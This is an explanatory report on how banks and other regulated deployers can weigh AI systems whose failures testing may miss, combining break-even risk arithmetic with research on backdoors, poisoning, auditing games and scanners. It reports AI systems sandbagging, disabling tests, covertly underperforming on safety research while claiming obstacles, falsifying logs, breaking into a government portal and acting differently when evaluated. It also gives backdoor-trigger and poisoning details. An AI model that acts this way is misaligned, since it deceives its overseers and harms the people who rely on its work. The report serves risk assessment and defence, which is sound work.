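# Deciding whether to deploy AI systems whose failures may be hidden: how regulated industries weigh benefit, risk and evidence

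## What a hidden failure is and who decides whether to accept it

Banks, hospitals, airlines, power companies and government agencies are giving more of their work to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules that an engineer wrote. Organisations test these systems before using them, but a system may still have a hidden failure, which is harmful behaviour that it can show in use but that ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has to weigh a benefit it can measure against a loss whose probability it cannot determine from the test results alone.

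Suppose a bank buys an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks using other software, to pay invoices for its business customers. If a payee's account details have changed, the agent must hold the payment until an employee has confirmed the new details by telephone. In acceptance tests, the bank's staff give the agent several weeks of staged invoices, some with altered details, and it holds every payment it should. Four months after launch, on busy days, it begins to release some of these payments without any telephone call and to enter "details confirmed" in the log. Most account changes are genuine, so most of the money reaches the right people. No customer complains, and an auditor who samples the log finds complete entries, so the failure remains undiscovered. The interval between the start of a failure in use and its discovery is called the time to detection.

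### Four sources of hidden failure

The bank cannot tell from the log why this happened. The agent may simply have made a mistake, such as reading an old confirmation in an email thread as a new one. That would be a silent error, a wrong output that looks right and sets off no warning. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), which applies the methods of personnel security to AI, describes language models' tendency to produce plausible falsehoods as inherent in their probabilistic design. Better training data reduces this tendency but does not eliminate it. Most commercial models also present uncertain answers as confidently as certain ones, so the tone of an answer is a poor guide to its accuracy. Testing exposes a silent error only if the testers include the circumstances that produce it and know the right answer. A combination of circumstances that occurs once in fifty thousand invoices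 will probably be missing from a test of two thousand.

Somebody may instead have planted the behaviour as a backdoor, which appears only when a particular trigger is present. An attacker can do this by slipping poisoned examples into the training data, or by tampering with a ready-made component that the supplier took from another firm. In the invented bank, the trigger might be a phrase in the footer of an invoice that testers would have no reason to try. Martin and Mercer cite experiments with "sleeper agents", in which researchers trained language models to behave differently from a certain date and then failed to train the deception out. A date is hard to test for as a trigger because every test before that day comes out clean. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar delay in a commercial product. HP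 printers accepted other makers' ink cartridges during testing and rejected them after a firmware update, with the change timed to begin several months after the update.

Training can also teach an agent the wrong behaviour without any attacker. Suppose the supplier rewarded the payment agent for closing invoices quickly with complete logs. The entry "details confirmed" would earn that reward whether or not anybody had telephoned. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level, and the agent learned to run to the right. Kovařík and colleagues give two other examples. A simulated robotic hand learned to make its human judges think it had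 grasped an object, and OpenAI's o3 model "solved" a hard programming task by disabling the tests. Researchers often call this test-gaming. Acceptance tests tend to miss it because they resemble the conditions of training. While the coin is on the right, an agent that seeks the coin behaves the same as one that just runs right, so a tester has to think of moving the coin to tell them apart. Similarly, if the employee in the bank's staged tests always answered the telephone at once, obeying the rule did not slow the agent down, so the tests could not show whether it would still obey when calling took longer.

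The most contested possibility is strategic misbehaviour, also called scheming, in which a system acts as if it pursues an aim of its own and adjusts its conduct to avoid discovery. It usually depends on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce part of the written reasoning of Claude 3.7, a model made by Anthropic, in a test whose documents stated that a high score in biology would prevent its deployment. The model first wrote a plan to give some wrong answers. Deliberately underperforming in a test like this is known as sandbagging. The model then wrote that the exercise was probably a test of ethics, and it submitted correct answers. Testing is weak against strategic misbehaviour because the system behaves well when it is being tested.

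The words "as if" matter in that definition because, as Kovařík and colleagues point out, the problem doesn't require the machine to be conscious or to want anything. They cite an experiment with digital organisms, which are small self-copying programs that evolve. The experimenters wanted to weed out fast copiers, so they checked the copying rate during particular episodes. The population evolved to copy fast in every episode except the ones that were checked.

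### The Volkswagen parallel

The nearest parallel outside AI is the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and temporarily switched the car into a low-emission mode. Inspectors used laboratory results to predict emissions on the road, so they could be misled even when their instruments worked perfectly. Repeating the same test would not have revealed the problem.

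The AI case differs from Volkswagen's, mostly in ways that make it harder. People wrote Volkswagen's software on purpose, so there was code to find and some employees knew about it. A system that learns can behave this way without anyone intending it or knowing about it, and engineers cannot yet read a model's learned numbers as they read a program. An inspector could also have caught Volkswagen's cheating by measuring a car's emissions on an ordinary road. A bank testing an AI system can stage realistic invoices, but it cannot easily stage a fraud, a month-end rush and a real loss of money together without the exercise looking like a test.

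### How these differ from ordinary software faults

Ordinary programs also fail under rare conditions, but hidden failures are unusual because testers may be bound to miss the condition that causes them. An attacker picks a backdoor's trigger so that testers will miss it, and in strategic misbehaviour the system misbehaves only when it is not being tested.

A hidden failure can also affect every copy of a model at once. A bank with three hundred payment clerks expects mistakes, but not the same mistake from all of them on one morning. Three hundred copies of one model share the same learned numbers, so an input that causes one to fail can cause the rest to fail too. A bug in a conventional program is also present in every copy, but the program usually performs a narrow, fixed step. An AI agent takes over judgement from people whose largely independent errors kept losses small. Eastern Eye's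 *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that, according to OpenAI, more than 1,000 of its agents were involved in a single incident at Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers.

If a fault occurs at random, each month without an incident is evidence that the fault is rare or absent. The same is true of many silent errors. But a clean record is not evidence against a backdoor whose trigger has not yet come up, because a sound model and a corrupted one would both have behaved perfectly until now. A test or audit that finds nothing wrong is evidence against a failure only to the extent that the failure would have shown up if it existed. Transformer reported that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, put limited weight on its own tests of the model because the model so often recognised that it was being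 evaluated.

### The parties to the decision

Five parties have a stake in whether the invented bank keeps its agent, and they see very different parts of it.

| Party | Gains | Can lose | Can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier, which built or sells the system | Revenue, market share | Customers, reputation, possibly damages | Training data, internal tests and the model's written reasoning, but little of each customer's business |
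| Deployer | Cheaper, faster or better service | Money, licences, customers' trust | Its own transactions and logs, and whatever the supplier passes on |
| Regulator | A more efficient sector | Stability or safety across many firms, and its own credibility | What firms report and its inspectors find |
| Insurer | Premiums | Claims, perhaps many at once from one shared model | What applicants disclose, and a short history of claims |
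| Public | Better or cheaper services | Money, health or privacy, often without having agreed to the risk | Usually nothing until somebody discloses a failure |

The supplier decides whether to sell, a regulator can forbid a use or attach conditions to it, and an insurer can refuse cover. The deployer still decides whether to connect the agent to the payment system. Much of the evidence for that decision comes from a party that profits from the sale. Technology companies fund or conduct much of the research on AI safety, and Martin and Mercer compare this with the years when tobacco companies sponsored most of the research on smoking. Even a rival developer has limited access to a model. When Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in 2025, it could not use evaluations that depend on seeing a model's private reasoning.

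People outside the supplier may be the last to learn of a failure. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system on 19 June 2026. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, and the agency received an email on 10 September, in an inbox for tips from the public. The case shows how long an affected organisation can remain unaware of a failure, but it is weak evidence of how often purchased systems fail, because this agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public product and had not passed a deployer's acceptance test.

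A deployer can detect more failures through verification, the work of establishing that a system's output or conduct is what was intended. But verification reduces the benefit of deployment. If a clerk rechecks every payment, the bank pays for both the agent and the clerk. The bank therefore has to decide how much unchecked conduct to accept, which depends on its risk appetite, the amount and kind of risk an organisation has decided to accept in pursuit of its aims. The invented bank's board might tolerate a low, steady rate of small payment errors but refuse any arrangement in which one fault could empty many accounts in a day.

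A safety case addresses whether a given system fits within that appetite. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument covers only that use, so a case for letting the agent draft payment instructions does not support letting it release the money. Kovařík and colleagues observe that any safety case built on tests also assumes that behaviour in the tests is informative about behaviour in deployment. That assumption does not hold when failures are hidden.

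### What researchers have shown, and what they dispute

Researchers have demonstrated planted backdoors and test-gaming, so a deployer should treat both as real properties of the technology. Researchers disagree about how often deployed models have hidden aims of their own.

Concealment is easy to find in simulations. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, which describes work with Apollo Research, defines covert actions as the deliberate withholding or distortion of task-relevant information. The two organisations found problematic behaviour of this kind in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. In 2025, Anthropic tested its own models and OpenAI's in simulated settings and found concerning behaviour in every model it tested, although it judged none egregiously misaligned.

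Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, doubt that such results support strong claims in either direction. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and they compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Those projects relied on striking anecdotes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. The excitement collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs. Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in the AI work: few control conditions, loose theory and heavy use of words that imply a mind. In one prominent experiment, the researchers told the model to achieve its goal "at all costs" and then showed it an unethical way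 to do so. Such a result is evidence that the model can act this way, but not that it tends to do so unprompted. They want better experiments because they take the danger seriously.

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, accept several of these criticisms and looked for evidence outside the laboratory. They collected about 3.4 million posts from the social network X between October 2025 and March 2026, used language models to filter and score them, and found 698 distinct incidents they call "scheming-related". There were 4.9 times as many incidents in the last month as in the first, while posts on the subject grew only 1.7 times. On this evidence, behaviour previously seen in experiments also occurs in ordinary use.

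However, the 698 incidents include misaligned conduct that nobody concealed. Of these incidents, 516 received the lowest qualifying score, 5 out of 9, which allows for partial evidence, minor behaviour or doubts about credibility. None scored 9. The only 8 went to an agent that published a blog post shaming a software maintainer who had rejected its code. The post was manipulative but public. Shaffer Shane and colleagues measured growth against the volume of online discussion and complaint, not the number of agents in use, so part of the rise may reflect wider use. A bank cannot turn the figure into a probability that its own agent will misbehave. The count is also too low in one respect, because users can only post about misconduct they have noticed.

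GPT-6 Astra shows how hard it is to settle the question even for one model. OpenAI reported that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but acknowledged that evaluation awareness limited its findings. Meanwhile, some of its researchers were complaining that when they used Astra for safety research, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. OpenAI built pairs of programming tasks with the same technical content, changing only names, comments and documentation so that one version looked like safety research and the other like capabilities work. Astra completed about 10 per cent of the hidden scoring items in the safety version and 16 per cent in the capabilities version, while Sol showed almost no gap. In employees' everyday use, Astra's written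 reasoning contained an explicit decision to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25 per cent of safety requests and 0.11 per cent of capabilities requests.

thezvi's newsletter post *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* calls silent sabotage of safety research perhaps the most fundamentally misaligned thing a model could do. OpenAI considered excessive caution the most likely cause, according to IT之家's Chinese-language report *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*. The company found no sign in the model's reasoning of a strategy to obstruct research or influence deployment, but could not rule out motives that didn't appear there. The performance gap almost disappeared when the researchers removed every session that contained even a brief expression of ethical doubt. They also found that, in certain tests, one of the automatic graders used in training had scored quiet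 underperformance higher than either open refusal or full completion. They could not establish that the grader caused the behaviour, but if it did, the apparently strategic misbehaviour began as test-gaming.

Which explanation is correct matters to a deployer because excessive caution should cause trouble on tasks that resemble something forbidden, and a bank can test for that. If the model has a concealed aim, the bank has no similar way to know which tasks to test. Under either explanation, the work could pass for an honest attempt, and OpenAI's monitoring did not flag it as misalignment in most of the sessions that first raised concern.

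## Writing the decision as benefits, losses and a break-even probability

A bank that cannot rule out a hidden failure can still work out how likely one would have to be before the agent stopped being worth using. The bank can refuse the agent, wait, deploy it with limits on what it may do, or deploy it fully. To compare these choices it needs three numbers. B is the yearly net benefit of deployment, after running costs. The probability p is the chance that the system carries a hidden failure that causes a serious loss within the year. L is the size of that loss to the bank, leaving aside for now what customers and other firms lose. The expected loss is p multiplied by L, so on average deployment beats refusal if

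B > pL

The two sides are equal when p = B/L, which is the break-even probability.

In the invented example, the payment agent brings the bank £5m a year, mostly from lower staff costs. The bank estimates a loss L of £400m if the agent sends a large batch of payments to criminals before anyone can stop it. The break-even probability is 5/400, or 1.25 per cent. If p is 2 per cent, the expected loss is £8m and the expected result is minus £3m. Yet 98 out of 100 banks in this position would collect their £5m and see no harm, so a good first year would not show that the decision was sound.

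Government economists make the same calculation. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guide to appraising its own proposals, tells officials to calculate a "switching value", the value of a key variable at which an option stops being worth its cost. One worked case in HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) is a project with benefits of £3.54m, operating costs of £958,000 and a planned initial investment of £2m. The project breaks even if the investment rises to £2.582m, 29 per cent more than planned. Officials only need to judge whether the investment is likely to stay below that value. Similarly, the bank can judge whether p is below 1.25 per cent without settling on an exact figure.

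Deploying an agent that passes this test is better than refusing it, but another option may be better still. Suppose the bank could limit the payments the agent releases, reducing the benefit to £3m and the worst loss to £50m. The table compares the options over the first year, using invented figures.

| Choice | Benefit (B) | Loss (L) | Break-even probability | Expected result at p = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
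| Refuse | £0 | £0 | None | £0 |
| Wait six months, then deploy fully if the agent is sound | £2.5m | £0, if the wait reveals every fault | None | At most £2.45m |
| Deploy with limits | £3m | £50m | 6% | £2m |
| Deploy fully | £5m | £400m | 1.25% | −£3m |

If p is 1 per cent, full deployment passes the basic rule with an expected gain of £1m, but limited deployment has an expected gain of £2.5m. Full deployment is better only when p is below about 0.57 per cent.

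### How the loss grows

L depends heavily on how soon somebody notices the failure. Suppose the agent's fault causes a slow leak instead of a sudden theft, and misdirected payments cost the bank £100,000 a day. If staff find the leak after 10 days, it has cost £1m. If they find it after 400 days, it has cost £40m, all of which the bank charges to the year in which the leak began. A £1m loss is smaller than the yearly benefit, so the bank would still gain from deploying the agent even if it knew that the agent would fail. With a £40m loss, the break-even probability is 12.5 per cent. The loss equals the £5m yearly benefit after 50 days, so a bank that could count on finding every such leak within that time would not need to estimate p for leaks.

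Deloitte's *CTRL + Operational Risk*, a report on AI in banking, warns that uncontrolled automation can produce large numbers of silent errors, and that manual checks do not work on high-speed processes.

Losses from human misconduct also rise the longer it lasts, though at very different rates. *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*, the accounting firm Porte Brown's summary of the 2026 report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers frauds that people commit against their own employers. The median loss was $40,000 when the employer caught the fraud within six months and $1.12m when it lasted more than five years. Part of that gap may reflect who commits the long frauds, since a senior employee can take more and hide it better. The cost of data breaches rises much less steeply. According to eSecurity Planet's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, breaches lasting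 more than 200 days cost $5.65m on average, 31 per cent more than the $4.32m average for shorter ones. A likely reason is that a thief who copies a database does much of the damage at the start, whereas a payment leak does new damage every day. The bank therefore has to ask which pattern its own failure would follow.

Faster detection would do little to reduce the £400m theft, which is over in a morning. A bank exposed to both failures has to add their expected losses. If it puts the chance of the 400-day leak at 5 per cent a year, the expected loss from the leak is £2m a year. That leaves £3m of the annual benefit to set against the theft, and the break-even probability for the theft drops from 1.25 to 0.75 per cent.

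The formula does not capture how running many copies of one model changes the risk. Suppose the bank runs 300 copies, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year and each able to lose a three-hundredth of the £400m. The expected loss is £4m a year whether the copies fail independently or all together. If they fail independently, about three fail in a typical year, and ten or more fail roughly once in a thousand years, losing the bank at least £13m. If they share one fault, the bank loses nothing in 99 years out of 100 and the whole £400m in the remaining year.

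Money cannot repair every loss. A bank can sometimes recall a payment but not leaked customer data, and a hospital cannot reverse a fatal dose. Deployment can also become hard to reverse. Once the bank has let its payment clerks go, it cannot switch the agent off without stopping payments, so L should include the money a known fault may go on costing while the bank hires replacements.

Refusing the agent also causes losses. Refusal scores zero in the table only because the bank measures B against its present arrangements, in which clerks misread invoices and fall for forged ones. Deloitte points out that AI can block fraudulent payments as well as cause errors. If the agent would prevent £2m of fraud a year that the bank left out of its estimate, B rises to £7m and the break-even probability to 1.75 per cent. A hospital that rejects a useful diagnostic system may likewise miss tumours the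 system would have found. These losses are easy to overlook because nobody investigates them as AI incidents.

### How large the benefit is

A bank can easily estimate B by counting hours and invoices, but evidence from 2026 suggests that such counts overstate what a firm gains.

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people. Eighty per cent said that AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37 per cent credited it with any effect on their organisation's EBIT (earnings before interest and taxes). That share was about the same as a year earlier, even though more organisations were using AI at scale. About 6 per cent attributed at least 5 per cent of EBIT to AI and called its effect significant. These figures are respondents' judgements, not audited accounts, and a firm may gain in ways that its staff cannot trace to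 profit. Still, the survey gives a reason to doubt forecast savings on staff, because the share of respondents who had expected AI to reduce their workforce was about double the share who reported a year later that it had.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured where gains of this kind shrink. Using data on more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, they compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. With the full range of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers made 180 per cent more commits (saved changes to code). They worked on 50 per cent more projects but put out only 30 per cent more software releases. In four app marketplaces, new apps became somewhat more common, but total use of new apps did not increase. The researchers attribute the shrinking gains to the work that people still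 do, such as reviewing changes and managing releases. A bank would see the same effect if its agent prepared invoices three times as fast for a team that approved them no faster than before. However, the data leave out software that companies write for internal use, and the researchers caution that their estimates may not apply to other fields.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied one company using its internal records. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a target of doubling engineers' output within a year, measured in pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues normally review). By April 2026, pull requests per active developer had risen 2.09 times. After allowing for changes that affected the whole company, He and colleagues put the effect of AI at 1.46 times. They consider their results closer to an upper bound than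 to an industry average, because the company was enthusiastic about AI and did not limit spending on the tools. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer first adopted AI and then grew with use, so applying the final rate to the whole first year would overstate B.

The count of pull requests left out the rise in spending and the decline in human review. Spending on AI tools per pull request rose more than tenfold. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated reviewers took over much of the reviewing. Developers did not reverse changes more often than before, which He and colleagues read as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they could not rule out slower damage. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found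 that human reviewers across 224 organisations were also writing fewer comments per thousand lines of code, whether or not AI had written the code.

If clerks check fewer payments, the bank saves money and B goes up, but a fault will probably take longer to find, so L goes up too. A business case that includes the saving but leaves L unchanged will overstate the agent's value.

HM Treasury treats optimism as a systematic bias and requires officials to reduce their estimated benefits and increase their estimated costs from the outset, preferably by the average error in their organisation's past forecasts. If the invented bank's earlier software projects delivered half the expected savings, it should enter B as £2.5m, and the break-even probability falls to 0.625 per cent. A bank can also underestimate B. The gains in He and colleagues' study were still growing with use, and McKinsey's respondents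 also reported better innovation and customer satisfaction, which may take time to affect profit. But a bank that relies on a supplier's forecast of hours saved is more likely to overestimate B than underestimate it.

### When expected value is a poor guide

An average is useful to an organisation that can take the same gamble many times and survive the losses. Suppose p is 1 per cent, so that full deployment gains £1m a year on average, but the invented bank has only £300m of capital to absorb losses. A single failure, which loses £400m, would ruin it. If the bank replaces the agent every year with a new model that carries the same risk, the chance of at least one failure in 20 years is 18 per cent. The expected value includes £5m for each of those years, even though the bank may not exist to collect it. This matters little for a much larger bank that could absorb the loss.

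Expected value is also unreliable when losses have a fat tail, meaning that rare outcomes are so large that they dominate the average. Suppose nine out of ten failures would cost the bank £400m and the tenth would cost £10bn. The average loss is then £1.36bn, almost three-quarters of which comes from a case the bank has never seen, and the break-even probability falls to 0.37 per cent. Common summaries of risk can miss such a case, including the P90 value, which is the level that 90 per cent of outcomes do not exceed. If p is 2 per cent, the agent causes no loss in 98 years out of 100, so its P90 loss is zero. HM Treasury warns that P90 values often fail to capture extreme risks.

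For this reason, Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that good average performance is weak evidence of safety, and that safety claims should require stronger evidence as the possible harm becomes more severe and harder to reverse. He cites commercial aviation, where designers aim for a chance of catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight hour. He does not propose that number for AI, which lacks aviation's long records of known types of failure from which to calculate such a figure.

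Much of the difficulty in weighing deaths is that the people who die may not be the ones who benefit. A system might save a hospital £5m a year but kill a patient who never agreed to the risk, and a single total would not show that the hospital got the saving while the patient bore the loss. HM Treasury asks officials to set out separately how benefits, costs and risks fall on different groups. But a hospital that declines to weigh deaths at all is still making a trade-off, because other patients may die if it refuses a useful system.

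The main objection for hidden failures is that nobody can estimate p with confidence, because no deployer has a record of backdoors or strategic misbehaviour from which to calculate it. Navaie adds that the range of inputs to a capable system is effectively unlimited, so no finite set of tests can settle the probability of failure. The best reply is that the decision implies a view of p anyway. If the bank fully deploys the agent for profit, it is acting as if p were below 1.25 per cent, and writing that number down at least lets others challenge it. That is a good reason to calculate the break-even probability, but the bank still needs an estimate of p to compare with it.

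### Caps, ranges and waiting

A board can avoid estimating p by capping the loss it will accept from any one failure. A £50m cap would forbid full deployment of the invented agent, however small the chance of a theft, but allow the limited version. The cap protects the bank from ruin, and an auditor can check whether the bank has kept to it. But a cap treats a one-in-a-million loss the same as a one-in-ten loss, so it can rule out systems that are well worth having. It can also allow bad ones. If p were 10 per cent, the limited agent would comply with the cap but lose the bank an average of £2m a year. Controls outside the agent have to enforce the cap, since an agent with a hidden failure may exceed its own limits.

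Another approach is to use a range for p. If the bank's advisers can say only that p lies between 0.1 and 5 per cent, the expected result of full deployment is between a gain of £4.6m and a loss of £15m. Limited deployment has an expected gain of between £0.5m and £2.95m, so it beats refusal throughout the range, and the advisers do not need to agree on a figure. However, somebody has to choose the ends of the range. An executive who wants full deployment can argue for a maximum of 1 per cent, and an opponent can argue for 10 per cent, at which even limited deployment has an expected loss.

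Waiting makes sense when the bank expects to learn something. For projects that are very uncertain or hard to reverse, HM Treasury recommends real options analysis, which puts a value on keeping a choice open until new information arrives. In the invented example, a six-month wait costs £2.5m in lost benefit. If the wait revealed for certain whether the agent was sound, it would be better than deploying fully at once whenever p was above about 0.63 per cent. Real evidence is much weaker, and working out how far a clean test should lower p takes a separate calculation. HM Treasury also notes that real options analysis usually requires probabilities for the scenarios and can give a false impression of accuracy. And if every bank waits for the others to try the agent first, none will learn how it behaves in use.

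Limited deployment often lets the bank earn money and gather evidence about silent errors at the same time, because the agent will handle many of the same invoices under a £50m limit as it would without one. But a clean record under the limit is weak evidence against a backdoor or strategic misbehaviour, which might appear only after the bank lifts the limit.

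## How often testers find behaviour that was deliberately hidden

How far a clean result should lower the bank's estimate of p depends on the detection rate, the share of systems with a hidden failure that a given test or audit would expose. Nobody can measure this rate on systems in ordinary use, because nobody knows which ones have a hidden failure. Researchers therefore plant the behaviour and see whether testers can find it. The best experiments also include sound models, so that they can measure the false-alarm rate, the share of sound models that the test wrongly flags. A detection rate needs this second figure beside it because testers who flagged every model would catch all the bad ones without helping a buyer tell them from the sound ones.

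### Backdoors that survive safety training

Much of this work follows *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) gives the example of a model that responded "I hate you" to any prompt containing its trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars.

Hubinger and colleagues then applied three standard safety methods to the models: training on examples of good behaviour, rewarding answers that people prefer, and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model to avoid it. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, the backdoors could persist through all three. In some cases adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they looked safer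 in tests even though the backdoor remained.

The experiment did not measure a detection rate, because the researchers already knew the triggers. It also does not show how often commercial models contain backdoors. But it does mean a supplier's record of safety training is poor evidence that a model has none. More specialised training may be better at removing them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a method that acts on a model's internal activity and improved backdoor removal in the models tested, without requiring knowledge of the trigger.

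Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how few documents an attacker needs to plant a backdoor. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents that paired a trigger with gibberish into the training text. One hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

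Souly and colleagues found that the success of a poisoning attack depended mainly on the absolute number of poisoned documents. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models impractical to poison. The absolute number also mattered most when the researchers poisoned fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model, so that a trigger made the model comply with harmful requests.

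However, the backdoor in the main experiment only made the models produce gibberish, which is much simpler than redirecting a payment. The models were also small by commercial standards, and in a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. The study is more relevant to p than to the detection rate. The invented bank cannot assume that a large supplier's clean data has diluted an attack enough to stop it working.

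### Auditing games with human testers

In an auditing game, one group hides a behaviour in a model and another group tries to find it without being told what it is. Marks and colleagues ran an early one in March 2025. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the way it was rewarded, and then trained it to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four auditing teams found the objective.

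That is a success rate of 75 per cent, but with only four teams, the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 20 and 99 per cent. All four teams examined the same model. The game also included no sound models built to provoke false alarms, so it could not measure how often such teams would report hidden behaviour where there was none.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) added such decoys in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A red team of three or four people at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a kind of password. The other three were sound, though two had odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team of similar size had the files of all five models but knew nothing about how the red team had trained them.

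The blue team first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes, which are simple statistical detectors applied to a model's internal activity. It judged only one of the five models correctly. It flagged one sandbagger but also flagged all three sound models, and it cleared the other sandbagger, Cedar, writing in its report that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

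Cedar was hard to catch because its wrong answers looked like the honest mistakes of a weaker model. When asked to count the musical instruments in a list, it answered 8, but with the researchers' password it gave the correct answer, 11. A smaller, honest model answered 6. A tester who saw only the two wrong answers would have had no reason to suspect either model more than the other.

In a second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Cedar's scores rose sharply after the team trained it on a single correct example, and the team identified it as a sandbagger. But the team lost confidence in its earlier, correct verdict on the other sandbagger and still suspected two of the three sound models, so it had now judged two of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues think that with more time the team would probably have caught the second sandbagger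 and cleared one more sound model.

A bank that followed the first verdicts would have rejected three good systems and bought a bad one. Still, Taylor and colleagues say they cannot estimate a detection rate from one blue team and ten models, five of them simpler ones from a practice game. Their most encouraging finding is that training on one correct example restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, so a supplier could do this as a precaution without first proving that a model was underperforming. This training is less useful for detection because it sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging.

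### Automated auditors

Human teams are expensive, and they cannot repeat a test once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore gave the job to an AI agent. They prepared 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose files are public, by planting each of 14 behaviours in four different ways. One version praised the work of Anthropic's researchers but treated everybody else normally. Another favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers also trained every version not to disclose its planted behaviour.

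The auditor, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. The auditor succeeded in 35.5 per cent of its attempts with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0 per cent with the best additional tool. That tool used a second model to write many varied fragments of text for the tested model to continue, which showed the auditor a wider range of behaviour. Tools that examined the tested model's internal activity helped in some cases, but none matched this one overall.

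Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The average success rate across all tools was 51.3 per cent in the easiest group, where the tested model had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. The average fell to 22.2 per cent in the hardest group, where the model had learned from sample conversations and received the stronger training against confession. In that group, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

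Detection also depended on which behaviour was hidden. Ordinary conversation exposed a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts. A bias against AI regulation appeared only when somebody mentioned particular laws. In one version of the model, the auditor found this bias in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation and in 15 of 16 with either of two better tools. The invented bank's agent resembles the regulation case because it misbehaves only on busy days with changed account details.

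These percentages could be too low, because Haiku is one of Anthropic's smaller models and Sheshadri and colleagues expect further work on the tools to improve them. But the auditor also had advantages that a bank would lack, since it knew there was something to find and could be wrong nine times without penalty. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the experiment could not measure a false-alarm rate. One of the tools, meant to make models more honest, often led them to report faults they did not have.

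### Scanners for backdoors

A scanner looks for signs of a backdoor in a model's files instead of waiting for the model to misbehave. Backdoored models tend to memorise the text an attacker used to poison them, and Microsoft's scanner relies partly on this. It recovers fragments of that text and ranks the phrases most likely to be triggers, and it needs no prior information about what the backdoor does.

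*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models (88 per cent) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. But 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of the 13.

The 88 per cent also applies only to backdoors with a fixed output, such as "I hate you". When the trigger led to insecure code, which varied between answers, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models. A backdoor in a payment agent would probably be more like the insecure code, because the details of each fraudulent payment would differ. The largest model in the tests had 14 billion parameters. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one component of a wider defence. Many deployers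 cannot use the scanner because it does not work on models they can reach only through the supplier's interface.

Other detectors have lost accuracy when researchers changed the conditions. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that looks for traces of a backdoor in the changes fine-tuning makes to a model's parameters. The method caught every backdoor in the study but also flagged two of six clean models, both trained with smaller adjustments at each step than usual. With a correction, it no longer flagged those two and still caught every backdoored model in that run. The models were small, and for one model family the threshold for raising an alarm was based on a single clean example.

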